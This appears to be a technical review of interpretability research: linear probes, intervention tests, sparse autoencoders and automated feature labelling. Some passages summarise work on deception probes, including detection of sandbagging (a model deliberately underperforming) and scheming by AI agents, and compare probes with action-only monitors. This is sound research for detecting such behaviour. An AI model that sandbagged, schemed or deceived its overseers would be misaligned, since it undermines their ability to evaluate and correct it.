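A text-only baseline is easy to build. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits logistic regressions, the same kind of classifier as its probes, separately to word counts, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length, and reports the best of the four. The gap between probe and baseline varies a lot. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-count classifier for sycophantic responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probe for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. Those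 probes may still detect something beyond wording, but most of their performance isn't evidence that they do.

### Transfer to new data

A probe that has learned the intended concept should also work on data from other sources, but Wang and colleagues' probes mostly did not. One Llama-3.1-8B probe scored 99.5% on its own datasets but caught only 42% of the malicious prompts in the AdvBench dataset and 29% of those in HarmBench. These figures depend on a fixed cut-off, so the probe may have missed some prompts because its scores shifted as a whole, even if it could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

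Yoo and Skapars used AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, and still found uneven transfer. They trained on role-playing scenarios and tested on three other kinds of deception, all on the same model. AUC was 0.87 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.71 on another, and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

They then tested whether the information was missing. They reduced the activations to the 100 principal components, or directions of greatest variation, of the role-playing data, and trained new probes directly on each new dataset. These probes reached 0.87 to 0.95, so a weighted sum could recover the information. The probe trained on the role-playing data had learned a different weighted sum.

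A search that added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUC on the new data, needed only 8 to 15 components. With these, a probe whose weights came only from the role-playing data reached an AUC of 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. These scores are an upper limit, and the search is not a practical method, because it used labels from the new data. The components the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set.

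Yoo and Skapars tested a method that needs no new labels. They had a language model describe what each component responds to and rate how well the component was likely to generalize. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.88 on the harder insider-trading set but only 0.66 on sandbagging. The method combines written descriptions with a learned detector, but nobody has tested by intervention whether the descriptions are right.

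More varied training data also helps. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that deception probes trained on neutrally worded examples fail after trivial changes of style, but that adding four styles to the training data makes them work on unseen styles too. Even these probes detect whether the model is operating under deceptive instructions, not whether it has deceived anyone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used larger probes and more training data. Its probes, trained on a dataset of falsehoods, detected scheming by AI agents in two quite different test environments and beat every monitor that had access only to the agents' actions, although false alarms may still be a problem in deployment. These later results suggest that narrow training data is a major reason probes learn superficial patterns, whereas Wang and colleagues concluded that the problem is inherent to probing.

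### Does decoding imply a linear representation?

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that even perfect decoding is weak evidence of how a network organizes information. If a network computes enough varied nonlinear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property, even if the functions are random. In their simulation, an untrained network received 256 randomly chosen cosine functions of two hidden numbers. A linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

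They propose three further tests. Reverse predictivity measures how much of the variation in the activations can be predicted from the property. Spectral concentration checks whether the directions of greatest variation are linear functions of the property. The third test is transfer to a different kind of data. In the simulation, a probe recovered the hidden numbers perfectly from both trained and untrained networks with 1,024 units. The numbers accounted for about 20% of the variation in the untrained network, 78% in a network trained to output them, and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights.

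Pretrained image models fell in between. Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes with known positions for people and animals, and probed Meta's DINOv3. A probe recovered 88% of the variance in position from DINOv3 and 33% from an untrained copy of the network, though a better-chosen penalty raised the untrained copy's figure to 66%. Position accounted for 18% of the variation in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. In one of two drawing styles, DINOv3's share was 35% of the most that any set of twelve position values could have accounted for. Probes trained on one drawing style also worked fairly well on the other, with the average correlation falling from 0.91 to 0.65. On two standard benchmarks, however, DINOv3 had lower reverse predictivity than its untrained copy.

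These tests are hard to pass because a property must dominate the activations. When a language model represents thousands of features in superposition, no single feature can account for most of the variation in its activations, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based tests underrate such features. Their comparison with an untrained network is easier to apply generally. If the same probe works almost as well on a network with random weights, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

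There are also theoretical reasons to expect some linear structure in transformers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) starts from the fact that parts of a transformer read the residual stream through fixed linear maps. For example, the final layer maps the residual stream to a score for each token. Suppose such a map recovers a feature as w·h, where h is the residual stream. If two contexts give the same value, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Everything this map can read about the feature therefore lies in a subspace that w determines, whatever the context.

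The theorem applies only to features that a linear map can already decode, so it can't show that a particular concept is one of them. It also implies that each of these features must have the same direction in every context. Saurez and colleagues infer that the word "France" should point in the same direction as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". On four datasets, 86% to 98% of the attention heads in LLaMA3-8B aligned class names more closely with examples of the right class than with other examples. This doesn't show that the names and their examples share a single direction.

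In their most useful experiment, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its final linear layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. The probe did succeed in some runs, where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle. When the probe failed, the model was still using the information, but not in a linear form.

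### Removing the information

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the model's activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT, an early transformer, and measured whether it got worse at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

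Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer later repeated part of the experiment with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). One of these methods, mean projection, removes one direction per class, from the mean of all other classes to the mean of that class. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before any removal.

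| Property | Probe accuracy | After repeated removal | After random removal | After mean projection | After random removal of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% | 79% | 94% |
| Fine part of speech | 90% | 12% | 56% | 65% | 94% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92% | 62% | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% | not tested | not tested |
| Start of phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | not tested | not tested |
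| End of phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% | not tested | not tested |

Probes could find phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting that information didn't harm BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that BERT uses the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might still use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer.

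The original method was too destructive to measure the size of an effect. For grammatical relations it removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random was nearly as harmful. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran it, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. With mean projection, removing the same number of dimensions at random was almost harmless, so they could attribute the drops in accuracy from targeted removal, which were smaller than with the original method, to the property itself. Giving the model the correct labels back also restored its accuracy almost completely. BERT does use grammatical relations and parts of speech to predict words, but far less than the 2020 figures suggest.

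### Why an accurate probe can fail under intervention

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, traced one cause of the gap between decoding and use to the way researchers fit probes. They compared three ways to find a direction for a numerical property:

- Ordinary least squares minimizes the squared error of the probe's predictions, with no penalty on the weights.
- Ridge regression minimizes the same error plus λ‖w‖².
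- Distributed alignment search ignores prediction. It adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it changes the network's output in the intended way.

They derived the weight that a regression probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ = 0 gives least squares. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has a small covariance with the property by chance. If its variance is tiny, least squares divides by almost nothing and the weight becomes very large.

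Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the property has a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the property, so its least-squares weight is 0.25. Another component is unrelated to the property and has a standard deviation of 0.001. Chance correlation in the sample typically gives it a weight of about 11, so it dominates the probe's direction, but it changes the probe's predictions by only about 0.01. The probe therefore decodes well, but an intervention along its direction changes almost nothing that the network responds to. With λ = 10,000, the two weights shrink to 0.19 and about 0.00001.

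Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts such as "[name] was born in 19", which the model continues with a digit for the decade. They took the activation for one person and replaced its component along a candidate direction with the same component from another person's activation. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its answer should move towards the second person's decade. They also used a toy transformer that tracks the probabilities of three hidden states, whose correct output they could calculate exactly. In the table, lower is better for both kinds of error, and the last column compares each direction with the one found by distributed alignment search.

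| Model | Direction | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Toy transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
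| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probes decoded best but failed completely under intervention. In Llama, their intervention error was the same as with no intervention. Ridge probes decoded less well, but they cut the error roughly in half and pointed in nearly the same direction as the one found by alignment search, although they had been fitted only to decode. Other directions at the same layer do change Llama's answer, so the failure of the least-squares direction is not evidence that Llama does not use birth year.

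Testing on held-out data exposed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge error barely changed. It did not expose the problem in the toy transformer, where the least-squares probe still decoded held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe but was useless for intervention. Chance covariance from sampling cannot explain the main result either, because the toy dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Low-variance components can evidently carry real information about a property without the network using that information, and least squares inflates their weights too.

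Emneby and colleagues also checked two other explanations. In Llama, least squares spreads its weight over many components that might have been effective in combination, but alignment search found no effective direction among the 100 with the most weight. Ridge regression also does not simply favour the components that vary most, since the best ridge direction gave little weight to Llama's largest component, whose variance was about 6,700 times the variance along the probe.

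They advise fitting probes with a range of penalties, intervening with each, and keeping the one whose interventions work best. In both models, intervention error fell and then rose as the penalty λ grew, while decoding error only rose, so choosing by decoding accuracy alone would have given too small a penalty. This method requires knowing the correct output after each intervention, which is easy for birth years but much harder for a concept such as deception. The evidence comes from one language model and one toy model, and the theory covers numerical properties, whereas most probes are classifiers.

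Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that something similar is true of classifiers. They pushed activations along each direction in their range, from the discriminant to the difference of means, and compared the effects at a fixed level of disruption to unrelated text. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best directions for changing behaviour had a larger λ than the best ones for decoding. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, its effect was about as large, so how much effect is lost by reusing a probe for intervention depends on the concept.

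A more accurate probe may be more likely to find a direction that affects the model's behavior, but accuracy doesn't guarantee it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a probe direction with a validation score of 0.71 had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.78 reduced the rate at which the model flipped its answers by 4.8 percentage points. But in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe decoded the truth perfectly, yet its direction had no consistent effect at small strengths. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), two equally accurate probes, one fitted before a normalization step and one after, differed by a factor of two in their effect on refusals.

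### Tracing where a probe's signal comes from

Intervening on a probe's direction tests how that direction affects later parts of the network. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, study which earlier parts produce the probe's score. They use a transcoder, a trained substitute for the MLP blocks that writes each block's output as a sum of a few features. The rest of the calculation can then be followed along linear paths, so they can estimate how much each feature contributes to any chosen number. Researchers usually choose the next token's score, but Palit and colleagues chose the probe's score, θ·x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the residual stream at one layer.

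They traced both numbers on the same prompts in Gemma-2-2B and then removed the features that appeared in only one trace. For a toxicity probe, removing the features specific to the probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features specific to the next token changed that token every time but moved the probe's score by less than 1. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them barely changed the truthfulness score.

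Unsurprisingly, the probe's score falls when the features chosen for contributing to it are removed. The unchanged next token is more informative, because it means that much of what made toxicity detectable was not needed for the model's immediate output. It might still matter for later tokens, which the experiment didn't measure.

The traces also show what a probe depends on without requiring a second dataset. Two first-layer features, which respond to insults about intelligence and to expletives and slurs, accounted for much of the toxicity score. The most informative feature for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. A feature associated with reasoning responds to choices such as "formal or casual", and one of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names, which are common in that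 dataset's false statements. The transcoder limits the accuracy of these descriptions because it can merge several features into one or miss some.

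## What do learned feature dictionaries add?

Researchers must choose a concept before training a probe, whereas a feature dictionary gives them thousands or millions of candidate concepts to name. They usually train the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce another model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a typical version. The encoder turns an activation x into a strength for each dictionary feature,

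fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths,

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts e, b, c and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. A popular alternative replaces the penalty with top-k selection, which keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

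Suppose activations have three coordinates and the dictionary has four features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The activation x = (2, 0.6, 0.8) equals both 2d₁ + d₄ and 2d₁ + 0.6d₂ + 0.8d₃. These two descriptions have the same reconstruction error, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which is 3λ for the first and 3.4λ for the second.

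The encoder still has to find the description with the lower penalty. If it uses the same four directions and every bias is zero, its scores are 2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Top-k selection with k = 2 keeps the 2 and the 1, and rebuilds x exactly. ReLU alone keeps all four scores and gives (2, 1.2, 1.6) instead of x, but biases of −0.8 on features 2 and 3 would set both to zero. The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. Lowering an active strength by δ adds δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by λδ, so the total is smallest when δ = λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the strengths become 1.95 and 0.95 instead of 2 and 1.

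The encoder's score, eᵢ · x + bᵢ, has the same form as a linear probe's, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. But the autoencoder learns its weights by reconstructing activations from few features. It can therefore learn a feature for a common pattern that nobody thought to look for, but may not learn one for a rare concept that matters to the researcher.

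A transcoder, the tool that Palit and colleagues used to trace probes' scores, has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from the block's input. The error term therefore compares x̂ with that output instead of with x. Shi and colleagues describe this as extending reconstruction from the activations to the computation of part of a layer. Each feature connects something in the block's input to something in its output. However, a transcoder can match the block's output through a different computation, and a trace through it would then be misleading.

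### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Early dictionaries came from very small language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each feature and then predict its activations from the description. These predictions were more accurate on average for dictionary features than for single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions or principal components, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. When the task was to identify indirect objects, editing a few dictionary features also changed a Pythia model's output more precisely than editing the same number of principal components.

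Templeton and colleagues showed that the method could work on a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Dead features, which never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, leaving about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million live ones.

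One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Others respond to sarcasm, sycophancy, deception or errors in code. Changing a feature's strength often changed the model's behaviour in the way the feature's description suggested. Templeton and colleagues warn that a feature for lying may show only that the model represents the concept of lying. They chose their main examples for having straightforward interpretations, so these don't show what a typical feature is like.

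Good interpretability scores aren't enough to show what a learned dictionary adds, either. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A more demanding test is whether a dictionary outperforms simpler methods on a useful task.

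### Comparisons with probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries help with classification. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, on subjects from grammar to whether a headline made the front page, and recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. For the dictionary method, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the activations directly.

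Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding dictionary methods to the available options improves the final test score. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data, because trying many dictionaries and reporting the best test result would have exaggerated their value. With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary method did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding dictionaries slightly lowered the average test AUC. Dictionaries gave no average improvement when training data was scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they did not help when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data came from a different source.

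One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. An accurate English label for this feature would not have revealed this failure.

The choice of baseline also mattered. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled each feature's strength over all the tokens in a text, the dictionary method beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they let the baselines combine tokens too. They suggest that a weak baseline may explain an earlier positive result from Anthropic.

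*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and for steering a model to write about them. The concepts came from existing labels for dictionary features, so each had a feature that supposedly detected it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini helped generate 144 training examples and harder test examples that used related words in a different sense. To evaluate steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score combined these so that one low rating pulled it down. The table averages results from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

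| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |

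Most of the dictionary's deficit in detection came from its labels. Using the training examples to choose a feature raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a good detector under a different label. But word counts did almost as well, which means the task required little knowledge of the model's internals. The linear probe was nearly the best at detection but steered worse than a dictionary feature, which fits the earlier evidence that accurate probes can fail when used to intervene on a model.

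Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the labels made this comparison unfair to dictionaries. They took the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each tag with features that fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. Using only the best matches, they steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as Wu and colleagues had with LoRA on several of the sites, though less well than with prompting. The results changed little when they skipped the step that selected features for their effect on the output.

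This result shows that some correctly labelled features influence what the model writes, but not that a dictionary has a feature for every concept someone might want to steer. The LoRA score also came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, whereas many of the tags were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. Labelling features this way requires labelled data, which removes one of a dictionary's main advantages over a probe.

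### New combinations of familiar concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found a weakness that probes and sparse autoencoders share. They created artificial activations with more concepts than dimensions, where only a few concepts were present at a time. The training data left out certain combinations of concepts. For example, concept 1 might appear with concept 2, and 2 with 3, but 1 and 3 would appear together only in the test data. A probe for concept 1 could then do well in training by relying partly on concept 2, but fail on the new pair.

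A linear probe can also fail for a geometric reason. When concepts outnumber dimensions, a boundary that is linear in the concepts may not be linear in the activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million requires about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, if the unknown constants in the formulas are 1. Many language models have a residual stream of about 4,000 dimensions.

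Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, but they did no better than probes. To find out why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the directions separately from the encoder. They used FISTA, an algorithm that finds the strength of each direction in an activation by repeated correction instead of in one pass. FISTA classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly when given the true directions, but did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder when given the directions the autoencoder had learned. The main problem was therefore that training had found the wrong directions.

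Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the strengths and updating the directions, did better with up to 500 concepts. It was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it also failed to find the right directions.

On Gemma-2-2B's activations, the classical method averaged 95.8% on eight text-classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a top-k sparse autoencoder. The order is the same as in the artificial experiments, but the gaps are small and these datasets don't test new combinations of concepts. No public benchmark holds out combinations of concepts in natural text, so it's unclear how much this failure matters for real language models.

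### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a dictionary recovered a model's own features, retraining the dictionary from different random weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. They trained two top-k dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same data in the same order, then paired their features to maximize similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and the figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

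Even with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had accurate descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful. Dictionaries overlapped more when they were trained for longer and less when they were larger. Dictionaries with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than top-k ones.

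Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the space of activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k dictionaries on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but they used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions, so this isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Most features reappeared almost every time or almost never.

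The unstable features mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more.

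The unstable features pointed in different directions in each run, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space, like different sets of axes for one space. A claim about any one of these features is therefore partly about a particular training run, though a claim about the space they share can be about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

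### Splitting, absorption and redundancy

Even a stable feature may not correspond to one concept. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several more specific ones. In absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing in some cases it should cover. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a feature for words starting with L may not fire on "lion" because another feature is specific to that word.

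The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular unit directions g and s, and the activation on "lion" is g + s. Using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along g + s needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the first-letter information, and the general feature does not fire on "lion". The rule "starts with L" would then have imperfect precision for the general feature, even if every example on which that feature fires fits the rule.

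Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for problems of this kind in more than 600 sparse autoencoders. They argue that dictionary features should be atomic interpretable units that correspond one-to-one with concepts, and that features with the largest average share of the total activation strength should count for more than rarely used ones. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently firing features accounted for 7.8% of the activation strength on an input.

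Zhang and Wang had a language model describe each feature, then rank three texts by how strongly the feature would respond. The ranking was fully correct 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time. The difference between the two groups is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven kinds of sparse autoencoder.

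The evidence on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. In one dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another fires on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together, and their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations in a separate set of prompts raised the score of the same chosen word, "aim", by a similar amount.

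They call this pattern sharding, because several features write roughly the same thing in different contexts. Sharding differs from absorption, where a specific feature fires on cases that belong to a general one. A sharded dictionary can look healthy because it has few active features per token and few dead ones, yet represent fewer distinct directions than its size suggests. Intervening on only one of these features may also underestimate how much the model relies on what they share.

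### Finding what nobody labelled

Wu and colleagues point out that the methods that beat dictionaries in their tests all need a concept to be specified in advance, and that the two approaches can complement each other. Kantamneni and colleagues' results illustrate this. While inspecting a feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, they noticed that it often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and that the labels were often wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample. Another feature helped them discover that AI-written texts in a different dataset usually ended in a full stop, while human ones more often ended in a space.

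Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed both problems by looking at dictionary features, and later confirmed that an ordinary probe could have revealed them too. On the mislabelled sentences, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression, though the two were about equally accurate overall.

Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, used a linear probe and learned feature dictionaries to study a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. They knew that the model had to track how many more bonds an atom could form, so they trained the probe to predict that number, and it was 99% accurate. Pushing activations along the probe's direction made double and triple bonds more likely. For other chemical concepts, they trained dictionaries of up to 8,192 features per layer and used hand-written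 patterns for common chemical groups to narrow down which features to inspect. They scored each feature by how much more strongly it fired inside a matching group than elsewhere in the same molecule.

The dictionaries contained more selective detectors for these groups than the raw activations or their principal components did. The patterns limited the search to groups that chemists had already listed, but some of the features were more specific than those groups. One fired only on the second of the two nitrogen atoms in a urea group.

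## How do language models label features, and how are the labels scored?

A dictionary can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually use an explainer model instead, a language model that reads passages on which a unit fires and writes a sentence about what they have in common. Unlike a verbalizer, which reads activation vectors directly, an explainer model is given only text and the strength of the unit's response. This method gives symbolic labels to learned units. Language models now usually score the labels too, and these scores are easy to misread.

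### Explain, simulate, compare

The standard approach comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how it works:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and find the ones that activate a neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
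3. Give the explanation to a simulator, another language model, which predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some test passages without seeing the true values.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

If a is the true activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²],

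where the sums run over all tokens in all the test passages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0. Most neurons fire so rarely that a few random passages might not activate them at all, so Bills and colleagues used five strongly activating passages and five random ones.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and larger models, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people.

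Part of the problem was that many neurons have no simple description. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in layer 10 that were easy to explain, by alternately writing a label and adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search optimised the score directly, so the gap exaggerates the improvement, but the result still suggested that directions could be easier to label than neurons.

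Bills and colleagues also tried an intervention test, replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones. They measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities, and compared the change with the effect of fixing the neuron at its average:

score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation).

This was expensive, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

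### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source interpretability tools, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would be too broad, and "stop after don't" would be too narrow.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that testing a label only on the passages that activate a unit most strongly measures recall and ignores precision. A label that is too broad can therefore score very well. Researchers have since introduced several other scores. The first two in this list come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), and the other four come from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025).

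- **Detection.** A language model reads the label and a mixture of passages, and decides which passages should activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** A language model sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Some passages have the activating tokens marked, and others have the wrong tokens marked.
- **Clarity.** A language model writes new passages from the label. The score measures how reliably these activate the feature more strongly than random passages do.
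- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates existing passages for whether they express the concept in the label. The score measures how reliably the feature is more active on passages that do than on passages that don't.
- **Purity.** This uses the same ratings, but checks whether the passages with the strongest activations all express the concept.
- **Steering-based faithfulness.** Experimenters change the feature's strength while the model writes, and a language model checks whether the concept appears more often in the text.

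Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUC − 1|, so a score of 0 means chance-level separation and 1 means perfect separation in either direction. Purity is average precision, a weighted average across activation cut-offs of the share of passages above the cut-off that express the concept. Each cut-off is weighted by how many additional concept passages it lets in.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 passages. The feature fires equally strongly on 20 of them, ten with "don't stop" and ten with "won't stop". It doesn't fire on the other 980, 20 of which contain "stop" in other contexts. Suppose also that a model given the broad label puts "stop" after "don't" or "won't" in one passage out of five. Detection here is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passages where the feature fires and the accuracy on passages where it doesn't. If the scorer applies every label perfectly and the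 feature fires on none of the random passages used for clarity, the scores are as follows.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Detection | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the word stop" (too broad) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| "stop after don't" (too narrow) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

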